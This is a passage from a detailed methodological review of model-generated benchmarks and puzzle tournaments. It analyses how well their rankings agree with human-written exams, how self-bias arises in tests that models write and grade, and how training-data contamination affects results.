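| GPT-5.2 (possibly a different setting) | 9 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner and GPT-5.2 Pro (substitute exam scores) | 8 | 0.36 |
| All three | 7 | 0.79 |

Leaving out any single model gives a rho between 0.13 and 0.58, with the highest value coming from excluding GPT-5.2. Ten models are therefore too few for a stable estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is −0.35 to 0.81 with all ten models and −0.14 to 0.90 without GPT-5.2. This doesn't mean Henniger and Poesia picked the exclusion to get the best result. For GPQA Diamond, excluding GPT-5 mini instead would have given a slightly higher rho of 0.68.

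The evidence is stronger for solving puzzles than for the overall rating. Without GPT-5.2, the share of rounds that a model won as solver correlates at 0.75 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.74 with GPQA Diamond, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.021. With GPT-5.2 included, the correlations fall to 0.48 and 0.61. This share includes rounds in which the solver got credit because the proposer's sample solution failed. Counting only the valid puzzles that each model solved makes little difference, giving correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 without GPT-5.2.

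Henniger and Poesia calculated 12 correlations for February. Three of them, all with GPT-5.2 excluded, have p-values below 0.05, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests.

The two exams agree with each other much more closely than the tournament agrees with either. Over the same ten models, the squared differences between the exams' rankings sum to 24, so rho is 1 − 144/990 = 0.85. This comparison may favor the exams, since their scores could come from the same settings. The exams' correlation is also 0.85 without GPT-5.2, so that model doesn't explain the gap.

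### Higher correlations in October

The October tournament had 18 entrants and many more duels, and its ratings agree better with the human-written tests. The correlations are 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, 0.77 with GPQA Diamond, 0.84 with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming on real software projects. These estimates are still imprecise, and one confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.91.

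Several things changed between the two tournaments, so the rise in the correlations is hard to explain. More duels make the ratings more reliable. The October pool also includes GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the rest. A model that comes last on both tests adds nothing to Σd² but increases the number of models, which raises rho. If GPT-4o came last on the exam as well as in the tournament, adding it would raise a correlation of 0.63 among the other 17 entrants to 0.69 among all 18.

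Random error in the ratings explains little of the remaining disagreement. Noise in two tests lowers the correlation between them according to

r<sub>observed</sub> = r<sub>true</sub> × √(reliability<sub>1</sub> × reliability<sub>2</sub>).

Rankings from repeat tournaments correlated at 0.95. If the exam had no error, the highest expected correlation between its ranking and the tournament's would be √0.95, or about 0.97. Correcting for the tournament's noise therefore raises the observed correlation only from 0.69 to about 0.71.

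Two human-written tests, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI, rank the same pool of models almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.96. They do so even though the first consists of specialist academic questions and the second of abstract puzzles that need almost no knowledge. The tournament's ranking differs from both much more than they differ from each other.

Human-written tests do not always correlate closely with each other. The correlation between Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro is only about 0.62, slightly lower than the tournament's correlation with Humanity's Last Exam. But a reasoning test should correlate more strongly with other reasoning tests than with a programming test, and the tournament correlates about as strongly with SWE-Bench Pro as with Humanity's Last Exam. The differences among the tournament's four correlations are too small to rank them, and they provide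 no evidence of discriminant validity.

With scores on Humanity's Last Exam held fixed, the three correlations (0.69, 0.72 and 0.62) imply a partial correlation of about 0.51 between the tournament and SWE-Bench Pro. These two may both measure something that the exam doesn't, such as skill at reading code. But even if every entrant had a score on all three tests, the confidence interval for the partial correlation would extend almost to zero.

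### Fifteen correlations and two corrections

Henniger and Poesia report 15 correlations for October, one between each of three tournament measures (overall rating, solving and proposing) and each of five benchmarks. Running many tests is likely to produce some low p-values by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, so a correlation remains significant at the 0.05 level only if its original p-value was below 0.05/15, or about 0.0033.

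The paper's text states that all 15 correlations survive this correction, but five of the adjusted p-values in its appendix are above 0.05. All 15 survive the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 2 × 0.05/15, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. All 15 results pass if and only if no original p-value is above 0.05.

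Two labels in the appendix also seem to be swapped. Its row for solvers resembles the row for proposers in the main table of correlations, and recalculating the correlations from the models' scores supports the main table's labels. Readers who use the appendix to judge whether solving or proposing better measures reasoning could reach the wrong conclusion.

Despite both errors, the tournament's ranking does have some relation to the others. But both corrections compare the correlations with zero, and a better baseline is 0.68, Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories. The tournament's correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is almost the same as that median. The highest of the four correlations, 0.84 with ARC-AGI, isn't clearly above it either, because with 18 models its interval would be about 0.61 to 0.94.

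### The five highest-rated models

Among the five models with the highest October ratings, the agreement largely disappears. With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the calculations are short:

| Benchmark | Σd² | Rho among the top five | Rho over the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 − 108/120 = 0.10 | 0.69 |
| ARC-AGI | 14 | 1 − 84/120 = 0.30 | 0.84 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 1 − 144/120 = −0.20 | 0.72 |

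This drop would be expected if the tournament and the exams both measure mostly general capability, which varies little among the best models. But a sample of five models is weak evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 57 of those would give a rho of 0.10 or more with any fixed ranking. Only perfect agreement or perfect disagreement would be significant at the usual level. The 95% interval around 0.10 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90, so the true agreement among the top models could be as high as in the whole pool.

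The February results illustrate this instability. Rho with Humanity's Last Exam is 0.36 over all ten models in that tournament but 0.60 over the five highest-rated. Rho with GPQA Diamond is also 0.60 over those five.

Tests that aren't generated by models also have trouble ranking models that perform similarly. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compares full benchmarks with small selections of their own questions, using results from hundreds of models, and finds that the two rankings agree more often when two models are further apart in performance. If a sample of the same questions can put similar models in the wrong order, we should expect a tournament with different questions to do so too. The low figures for the top five are therefore a reason to doubt the tournament's order of the leading models, but they don't show that the exams rank them correctly.

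### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

Among the top models, the rankings disagree most strikingly on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The tournament rates GPT-5.4 about 300 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 85% in a duel between the two, but GPT-5.4 scores lower on four of the five comparison benchmarks.

The tournament might reveal a real difference in reasoning that the exams compress, because exam scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, whereas a rating has no upper limit. The exam results are also less decisive than they look, because GPT-5.5 would win at least four of the five benchmarks about 19% of the time if the two models were equally good and each benchmark favoured one of them at random.

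However, the two models solved nearly equal shares of the valid puzzles they received, and the rating gap comes from how often opponents failed to solve their puzzles. GPT-5.5 also seems able to solve most of the puzzles GPT-5.4 writes. Each pair of entrants met six times, and GPT-5.4 set 42 puzzles for GPT-5.5. At GPT-5.4's usual error rate, about 39 of these would have been valid. GPT-5.5 failed on only 12 valid puzzles in the whole tournament, so even if GPT-5.4 wrote all 12, GPT-5.5 solved more than two-thirds of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles. GPT-5.4's opponents as a group solved barely a third.

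A model needs considerable ability to write puzzles that it can solve but most other models can't, and some of that ability is surely reasoning. But GPT-5.4's 300-point lead over GPT-5.5 comes almost entirely from setting puzzles, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 reasons better on problems written by others. The case for finer measurement would be stronger if GPT-5.4 also did better on new, harder problems that neither model wrote.

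### Smaller tournaments and different reference tests

Gould and colleagues compared SKATE, which rates models only on their answers, with four established tests. Its ratings correlate at 0.92 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and at 0.90 with scores on GPQA Diamond. They correlate at 0.58 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam and at 0.30 with scores on a test labelled "BigBench Hard". The comparison with MMLU-Pro covers six models and the others cover five, so the differences between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

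As Gould and colleagues suggest, the models' low scores explain the low correlation with Humanity's Last Exam. All five scored between 3.3% and 5.3%. On 2,500 questions, a score of 4% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and four of the five models are within 0.7 points of one another. The exam is so hard for these models that their order on it is largely random, and no tournament could be expected to reproduce it.

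The 0.30 correlation is harder to interpret because its label, BIG-Bench Hard, may be wrong. The citation is to BigCodeBench, which tests code generation. If the scores come from BigCodeBench, results on SKATE's code-tracing questions agree least with the only reference test about code. The difference between tracing a program and writing one may explain this, but a correlation over five models can't show whether it does.

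SKATE also misses one large difference between models. It rates Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 almost equally, at 21.8 and 21.7, although they score 42.3% and 62.1% on MMLU-Pro. This barely affects the rank correlation, because the two models only swap neighbouring places.

In *League of LLMs* (2025), models evaluate one another without human scoring or a fixed set of problems. The resulting mathematics ranking correlates at 0.74 with MATH500 and 0.71 with the 2024 AIME contest. The programming ranking correlates at 0.81 with HumanEval and 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, so the measured agreement depends on the reference test even when the generated ranking is the same. *League of LLMs* attributes the discrepancies to differences in what each evaluation emphasises, though some could be noise.

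### How averages and easy questions affect agreement

Generated versions of ordinary exams can rank models very similarly to the originals. *YourBench* (2025) generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from source documents and tested eight models on both the old and new versions. The models' average scores over the seven subjects ranked them in exactly the same order on both versions (rho = 1.00). Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, however, rho was only 0.30.

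Part of the difference is harmless, because the second correlation falls if the generated version of an easy subject turns out to be hard, even if the models keep the same order within that subject. Averaging also reduces random error, but it removes each model's particular strengths and weaknesses too, leaving mostly general capability. The perfect correlation is good evidence that generated questions can sort eight models by overall ability, but much weaker evidence that a generated test in one subject, such as chemistry, measures ability in that subject.

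Agreement also depends on which model writes the questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares human-written test sets with sets that models wrote from documents. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, the rank correlation was 0.753. Its questions were too easy, so the models' scores were close together and they ranked in an unexpected order. The study suggests that some models write long, detailed questions that make the answer easier to find. Combining questions from several models only partly helps.

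Other researchers have found that generated questions tend to be easier. *SHELF* (2026) describes work by Gill and colleagues, who had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions were valid by the original guidelines but easier for models than the human-written ones. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), 14 models graded mathematical proofs, and their grades matched the reference grades slightly better on synthetic data than on expert-labelled data. The gap was 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

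The models' scores (not ranks) on the synthetic and expert-labelled proofs still correlated at 0.89. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash in thinking mode, which did markedly worse on the synthetic set than on the expert-labelled one. A high correlation can therefore hide a serious error about one model, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to use that model.

A uniform reduction in difficulty would not change the ranking, but easy questions bring the strongest models close to the maximum score, where small errors decide their order. Tournaments reward difficulty, which may give them an advantage over asking a model to write an exam.

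### Building a test to match a known ranking

*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of agreement between rankings, and it gives the model that writes the benchmark the ranking it has to reproduce. AI agents were asked to build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks of agents' work: SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

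The researchers chose ten recent models for each benchmark. The agent building the substitute benchmark saw the scores of seven of them, along with records of how they had worked on the original tasks. It had 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program to mark the answers. It could test the seven models on its tasks, compare their ranking with the one from the original benchmark, and revise as often as it liked. It could not test the other three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6) or see their scores. Afterwards, the researchers collected fresh answers from all ten models.

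The results below show rho over all ten models. They also show how often the substitute put a pair of models in the right order when the pair included at least one hidden model:

| Model that built the test | Terminal-Bench 2.1: rho | Pairs with a hidden model | SWE-bench Verified: rho | Pairs with a hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.467 | 75% | 0.588 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.055 | 42% | 0.288 | 68% |
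| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.297 | 58% | −0.193 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.042 | 58% | 0.190 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.176 | 33% | 0.137 | 32% |

The average rho over the ten attempts is 0.16. Counting all the models, the substitutes order 53% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 50% for random ordering. This scoring is slightly harsh, because a tie on the substitute counts as an error. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generated benchmarks are far from reliable substitutes. They also suggest that better coding models build better benchmarks, which fits Claude Opus 4.7's results but not GPT-5.4's negative correlation on Terminal-Bench.

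Some attempts show that an agent can fit a test to the models it has seen without measuring what the original benchmark measures. DeepSeek V4 Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified ordered 70% of the visible pairs correctly, but only 14% of the pairs with a hidden model. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its marking criteria and reached 75% on the visible pairs during construction, but the final version of its test reached only 55% on fresh answers from the same seven models.

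Claude Opus 4.7's substitute for SWE-bench Verified had the highest rho and could tell some models apart, but it gave the three hidden models identical scores, so it was useless for choosing between them. Two of the three, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 itself, were among the strongest models of their time. The substitute also overestimated scores by 22 percentage points on average and shrank the differences between models to about a quarter of their original size.

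These correlations are much lower than those of The Token Games, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. All ten models were recent and capable, so the pool had no weaker model like GPT-4o to raise the agreement. The percentages in the table also imply that three of the 45 pairs of models tied on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that many scores were close. A score of 70% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores. The substitutes also asked for single answers, whereas the originals test long tasks that require tools.

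Even so, their low agreement is closer to what a developer would see when comparing current models with a generated test. The agents could see the scores, an advantage that no tournament has, and most of them still could not reproduce the ranking.

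## Experiments on whether a generated test favours its author

A generated test can rank models wrongly if it favours the model that wrote it. Researchers call this self-bias, and it matters most among models of similar strength, where a small advantage can decide the order. The most detailed experiment concerns translation, where models both wrote the tests and graded the answers. A program usually marks reasoning tests, so the results apply to them only to the extent that the bias comes from writing the tests rather than grading the answers.

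### Three models that each ranked themselves first

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the text's author graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They define the bias of model i as

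bias<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>ii</sub> − (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>,

where r<sub>ij</sub> is the average rank of model i on the test that model j wrote and graded, and n is the number of models. A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own test than on its peers' tests. For Claude Opus 4, the calculation is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550.

| Translator | Test by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude Opus 4 | Bias |
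|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model came first on its own test. Averaged over the other two models' tests, the ranks were 1.48 for Gemini, 1.52 for the third model and 1.67 for Claude. (All the ranks are close to 1 because ties were common and tied translations share the better place.) Even the smallest bias is larger than the gap between Gemini and Claude on this average. Only Gemini also came first by this average, and Claude, which came last, had the largest bias towards itself.

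The tests no longer disagree if we exclude each model's result on its own test. GPT-4.1 beats Claude on Gemini's test, Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's test, and Gemini beats GPT-4.1 on Claude's test. All three results fit the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude.

The formula treats the peers' average as the truth, but here that average comes from only two models, which may themselves be biased. The formula therefore measures favouritism relative to those peers, not error relative to a human judgment.

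### How much comes from writing and how much from grading

To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues replaced the test-writing model's grades with scores from MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
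|---|---|---|---|
| Own texts, outside grader | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Human texts, own grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Own texts, own grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, because a model that grades its own test favours itself significantly more than an outside grader does. That comparison shows how much grading adds to the bias from writing the test, but not how much writing adds to the bias from grading. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, the bias was larger on human texts. This comparison is rough because the texts differ between the two conditions, but only Claude's results clearly fit the claim that the biases compound. Grading seems to be the larger source of bias for all three models.

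Models also grade generously on hard questions. When frontier models judged answers to the unsolved questions in *UQ*, Gemini strongly favoured its own answers, OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. The bias was smaller in o3 than in the weaker o3-mini, and combining several rounds of checks by o3 removed most of it.

### Why writing a test helps

One explanation is that models avoid writing texts they would struggle to translate. The main experiment could have encouraged this by requiring them to supply an English translation with each text. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without this requirement, the translations scored 8.5 on MetricX-QE, where lower is better. With the requirement, they scored 2.7. Claude's score only improved from 4.1 to 3.9.

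But an easier text helps every translator, and dropping the requirement didn't reduce the bias. The bias on Bemba, averaged over the three models, was −0.47 with the translations and −0.51 without them. Avoidance therefore explains little of the favouritism in this experiment.

The other explanation is that models handle their own style better. A model writing in a language it knows poorly uses a narrow set of words and patterns, so its texts resemble one another even when their topics differ. Sometimes the text breaks down into repetition. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained ten or more repeated four-word sequences, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, yet Gemini translated it into a clean sentence about the uses of a phone. Clean translations like this were rare. Gemini carried the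 repetition into English for 90% of its own broken Aymara texts, and the other two models did so for 94%.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found better evidence for the second explanation. From each model's 200 texts, they selected the 50 that most resembled the model's other texts and the 50 that least resembled them. With the outside grader, every model's bias was smaller on the least similar texts: −0.17 rather than −0.24 for Gemini, −0.20 rather than −0.30 for GPT-4.1, and +0.05 rather than −0.21 for Claude. When each model also did the grading, Gemini's bias was still smaller on the least similar texts (−0.25 rather than −0.40), but Claude's was only slightly smaller (−0.60 rather than −0.69), and GPT-4.1's did not differ significantly.

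### Where the bias was small

The bias was large only when the models wrote in languages they were weak in. When they wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no model's bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. A similar pattern appeared when the models wrote open-ended questions for chatbots. The bias for both Gemini and Claude was within 0.07 of zero in English and Korean, but in Bemba it was −0.39 for Gemini and −0.18 for Claude.

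GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this pattern, since its bias was about −0.2 in all three languages. Ties may account for part of that figure. GPT-4.1's English test also gave the other two models better ranks than the other tests did, which would happen if the test gave many answers the same grade.

A test can also show little bias because it is too easy. On Gemini's Chinese-to-English test, Gemini gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and its rivals' 5.998. Reasoning tests for frontier models have to be hard, so they may be more like the Bemba tests than the Chinese ones. But nobody has shown that a model leaves the same kind of signature in a difficult puzzle as in a language it barely knows.

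Frontier models also ranked much weaker models with little bias. All three put Gemma3-27B first, Mistral-Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. The only notable disagreement was that GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3-32B a quarter of a rank lower than the others did. Self-bias could not arise because none of the three weaker models had written a test. But the gaps between them were also about half a rank or more, while the best and worst frontier models were less than a fifth of a rank apart on their peers' tests. Changing the weaker models' order would therefore take a larger bias. This makes a generated test least trustworthy when its author is compared with models of similar strength.

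### Questions with a single correct answer

An answer key stops a model from rewarding its own style when marking, but the model can still choose the questions and often writes the key. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and QwQ-32B, write multiple-choice tests modelled on two human-written benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. All seven then took every test.

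Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score of all seven models. Self-bias is this relative score on the model's own test minus its relative score on the human-written one. If the seven models average 60% on both tests, and one model scores 60% on MATH and 66% on its own test, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Easier tests can't explain these averages, because the seven models' biases on any one test sum to zero.

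Yuan and colleagues then separated three sources:

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, with the model's answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topic | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | Human questions and answers, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

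The paper attributes 67% of the bias in mathematics to wrong answer keys. That is a share of the sum of three sources, which is 0.137. The total bias is only 0.103, so the sources overlap somewhat. The figure for topics is also approximate because o3-mini was used in place of human experts.

Wrong keys help because a model that makes a mistake in the key tends to make the same mistake in the test. Let p<sub>i</sub>(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers independently, the two agree with probability Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(y)². Call the average of this over T models E₁, and let E₂ be the average agreement over all pairings of a key-writer with an answerer. Yuan and colleagues prove that

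E₁ − E₂ = (1/(2T²)) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> (p<sub>i</sub>(y) − p<sub>j</sub>(y))²,

which can't be negative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one model picks the right one 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. They agree with their own keys 52% and 82% of the time, for an average of 67%, and with each other's 58% of the time. The average over all four pairings is 62.5%. The result holds only on average, since the weaker model here does better with its rival's key than with its own.

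This source of advantage disappears if a program computes or checks the answer. In The Token Games, a proposer whose sample solution is wrong loses the round. Xu, Jin and colleagues ran a mathematics tournament in which a model checks disputed answers. Their tournament limits the advantage by capping the difficulty of any problem its author got wrong at the average difficulty of the problems that author got right.

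The remaining effects, topic and style, add up to about 0.045 in mathematics. For a model that scores 60% in a group that also averages 60%, this amounts to nearly three percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two close rivals. The figure could be higher in a tournament, because Yuan and colleagues asked for questions that matched an existing benchmark, whereas a tournament rewards a model for finding problems that only it can solve.

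### How a filter can create favouritism

In SKATE, each player answers its own question and its rivals', and the prompt states that every correct answer earns a point, including those to its own questions. Gould and colleagues compared each model's success on each author's questions with the other players' success on them. They then repeated the comparison using only questions that the author answered correctly with a probability above 0.55, which left none by Claude Haiku 3.5. Of the other five models, four now did best, relative to the other players, on their own questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close.

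The filter alone can produce this result. Suppose one of two equally good models writes 100 questions, each model answers 60 correctly, and their successes are unrelated. If we keep only the 60 questions that the author got right, its score rises to 100%, while the other model gets about 36 of those 60 right and stays at about 60%. The author now leads by 40 points, even though writing the questions gave it no advantage. Filtering by the other model's answers would have made that model look favoured instead. In practice, questions that are easy for one model are often easy for others, which makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it.

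Gould and colleagues describe the filtered result as a capacity for self-preference in a system that checks that it can answer a question before asking it. They are right in that sense, because such a system would gain an advantage whatever the reason. The result doesn't show that the models knew their own strengths and wrote questions to suit them. To test that, one could also filter each model's questions by a rival's answers, and see whether filtering by the model's own answers produces the larger gap.

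### Relatives and authors in The Token Games

Henniger and Poesia tested whether models do better on puzzles written by models from the same laboratory. They fitted a logistic regression to the rounds of their tournament, with one term for each proposer, one for each solver, and one for whether the two came from the same laboratory. The proposer and solver terms account for puzzle difficulty and solver strength. The same-laboratory term shows whether, for example, GPT-5.5 solves GPT-5.4's puzzles more often than difficulty and strength would predict.

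The test found no advantage for models solving puzzles written by another model from the same laboratory. The odds of solving these puzzles were 1.03 times the odds for puzzles from other laboratories' models, a difference of about half a percentage point at the usual success rate. When the researchers shuffled the laboratory labels at random, 87% of the shuffles produced an effect at least that large (p = 0.87). This is useful evidence against the idea that models do well on puzzles written in a familiar style by a model with similar training. The evidence is limited because only 23 of the 153 pairs of entrants share a laboratory, and 20 of those are from OpenAI or Anthropic.

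The test can't show whether an author gains an advantage by choosing the subject of its puzzles. Suppose GPT-5.5 set so many cryptography puzzles because it is unusually good at cryptography. Its opponents, related or not, would then fail more often. The regression would assign all those failures to GPT-5.5's proposer term, which doesn't separate them from failures on puzzles that are hard for every model. No model in the tournament plays itself, so the rounds provide no direct comparison between an author and other solvers.

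The published results do allow a rough check outside the duels. Grok 4 Fast was one of the three models that later attempted all the valid puzzles, and it was also an entrant, so it attempted its own puzzles along with everyone else's:

| Author of the puzzles | GPT-5.4 nano solved | Qwen3.8 27B solved | Grok 4 Fast solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94% | 87% | 74% |
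| Qwen3.7 Max | 93% | 85% | 74% |
| All 18 entrants | 81% | 77% | 57% |

Judging by the other two solvers' results, the puzzles in the first three rows are similarly difficult, but Grok 4 Fast scored about 18 points higher on its own puzzles. Part of this must come from filtering like SKATE's, because the rules had already removed the 29% of its puzzles that it had solved incorrectly. The check can't separate that effect from a real talent for the topics it chose. Either way, a benchmark that counted Grok 4 Fast's success on its own puzzles would overrate the model.

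The tournament's solving scores avoid this problem because they never include a model's own puzzles. Its overall ratings are more vulnerable to it, because they depend mainly on setting puzzles, and a model gains by choosing topics that only it has mastered.

### Remedies

Having several models write the test is the remedy with the best support on reasoning tasks. Yuan and colleagues first tried to improve individual questions by having the models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and correct one another's answer keys. In mathematics, this lowered the average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests written by different models then lowered it to 0.022, and weighting the models unequally lowered it to 0.014. Over the whole process, the correlation with scores on MATH rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Results were similar for language understanding and commonsense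 reasoning.

The bias fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven, mostly through dilution, since each of the seven models writes only a seventh of the test. The weighting is riskier because it favours authors whose tests agree with the combined result. It would penalise a test that was right where the others were wrong, and it can't remove errors common to all the models.

Another remedy is to leave out a model's own items when scoring it. Xu, Jin and colleagues do this in their mathematics tournament, both for solving scores and for estimates of difficulty. The clearest measurement of the effect of doing so comes from a study of tool use, *DynamicMCPBench*. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models from several families write tasks for AI agents, such as retrieving information from one online service and using it in another. A program checks whether the agent produced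 the required effects. On average, models scored only 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks written by their own family than on the rest.

Some models were far from that average. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks that its own family had written and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini had a gap of 28 points. These gaps could partly exist because the models' own-family tasks were easier, which could be checked by comparing other models' scores on the same tasks. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.997, but GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third.

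This remedy takes little effort and needs no new data, so a benchmark with several authors has little reason to omit it. It doesn't make the test neutral, because each model is still tested on the topics the other models choose most often and never on its own.

Testing a proposer's puzzles on outside solvers can show whether they are hard in general or only for the opponents it faced. In The Token Games, ranking the 18 proposers by the average failure rate of the three later solvers gave almost the same order as the duels (correlation 0.99). Henniger and Poesia reasonably infer that the duels measure the difficulty of the puzzles rather than the weaknesses of particular opponents. But a puzzle that is easy only for its author would also look hard to outside solvers. To detect self-bias, the author has to attempt the puzzles alongside solvers of similar strength, as Grok 4 Fast did by chance.

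The only direct evidence on filtering for diversity comes from translation. SKATE applies a similar filter to a reasoning task by banning near-duplicate questions, but all its results on self-preference come from games with this rule, so they can't show whether the rule helps. For puzzles, limiting topics might work better than limiting similar wording, because two cryptography puzzles can look quite different and still favour a model that is good at cryptography. Xu, Jin and colleagues limit topics by dividing problems equally among six areas of mathematics, although the model writing the problems can still favour certain topics within each area.

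## Contamination through shared training data

Self-bias helps one model at the expense of the others, whereas shared training data can affect every model in a tournament at once, because developers draw on much of the same text. A puzzle that a model writes during a duel can't have leaked word for word, but contamination can still enter in four ways. The author may recall a known problem or write an equivalent one. The solvers may have trained on the same kind of task. All the models may also share a gap, so that no author tests it.

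### Recalled problems

The clearest case of recall in The Token Games involves the genesis block, the first entry in Bitcoin's public ledger. Bitcoin's inventor completed the block by finding a number that, once added to the block's other data and hashed twice, gave a hash beginning with a long run of zeros. GPT-5.5 wrote a function containing the other data and the final hash, with the number as the answer to find. There are about 4.3 billion candidates, and the hash can't be used to narrow them down. Claude Opus 4.7 still answered correctly with 2,083,236,893, because it remembered the number. The round was a draw, so neither model gained a point, but the correct answer counted towards Claude Opus 4.7's share of valid puzzles solved.

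Henniger and Poesia take this round as a sign that recall is usually a poor strategy, since an opponent may have memorised the same material, and that duels should therefore encourage proposers to invent new puzzles. The scoring rule supports only part of this argument. Proposers lose no points in a draw, so a recalled puzzle with a correct answer can't lose a point, and it earns one whenever the opponent fails to recall it. Ten of the 18 entrants lost more points than they gained as proposers, so they would have done better by correctly recalling famous constants, even if every opponent knew them.

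The argument is stronger for the best proposers. GPT-5.4 gained about 0.54 points per puzzle, so recalled puzzles would have scored better only if they defeated more than 54% of its opponents. But the argument also assumes that models remember the same things. A model that remembers more can win by choosing facts its rivals never learned, which rewards obscure knowledge rather than invention. The main risk for such a model is remembering a fact incorrectly. GPT-5.5 once got one digit wrong when reproducing a 64-digit cryptographic constant, which is enough to spoil a puzzle of that kind.

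Recalling a problem is also different from recalling its answer. Fermat's equation, which Gemini 3.1 Pro set in another round, is a famous problem, but a solver who knows only the method still has to do the calculation. Organisers could tell the two apart by changing the numbers. The method still works if 109 replaces 61 in Fermat's equation. But if one digit of the Bitcoin data changed, the remembered number would be useless, and reasoning would not find a replacement in a reasonable time. Henniger and Poesia don't estimate how many of their puzzles depend on recall, but running this check on a random sample would give a rough figure.

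### Disguised equivalents

A puzzle with new wording and new numbers can still be familiar to a model. DeepSeek V3.2 used its own numbers in its miniature RSA puzzle, but a model trained on a worked RSA exercise has already seen every step of the solution.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They searched for semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, covering 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes. A program picked out the passages closest in content to each test item, and a model judged which were duplicates.

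Researchers searched training data and found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did this with different variable names and a different method. The filters that developers use to remove test items missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

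To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the other, as well as on a control benchmark from a related field. Where they tried several kinds of duplicate, the table gives the range:

| Benchmark | Unseen half, before | Unseen half, after | Control, before | Control, after |
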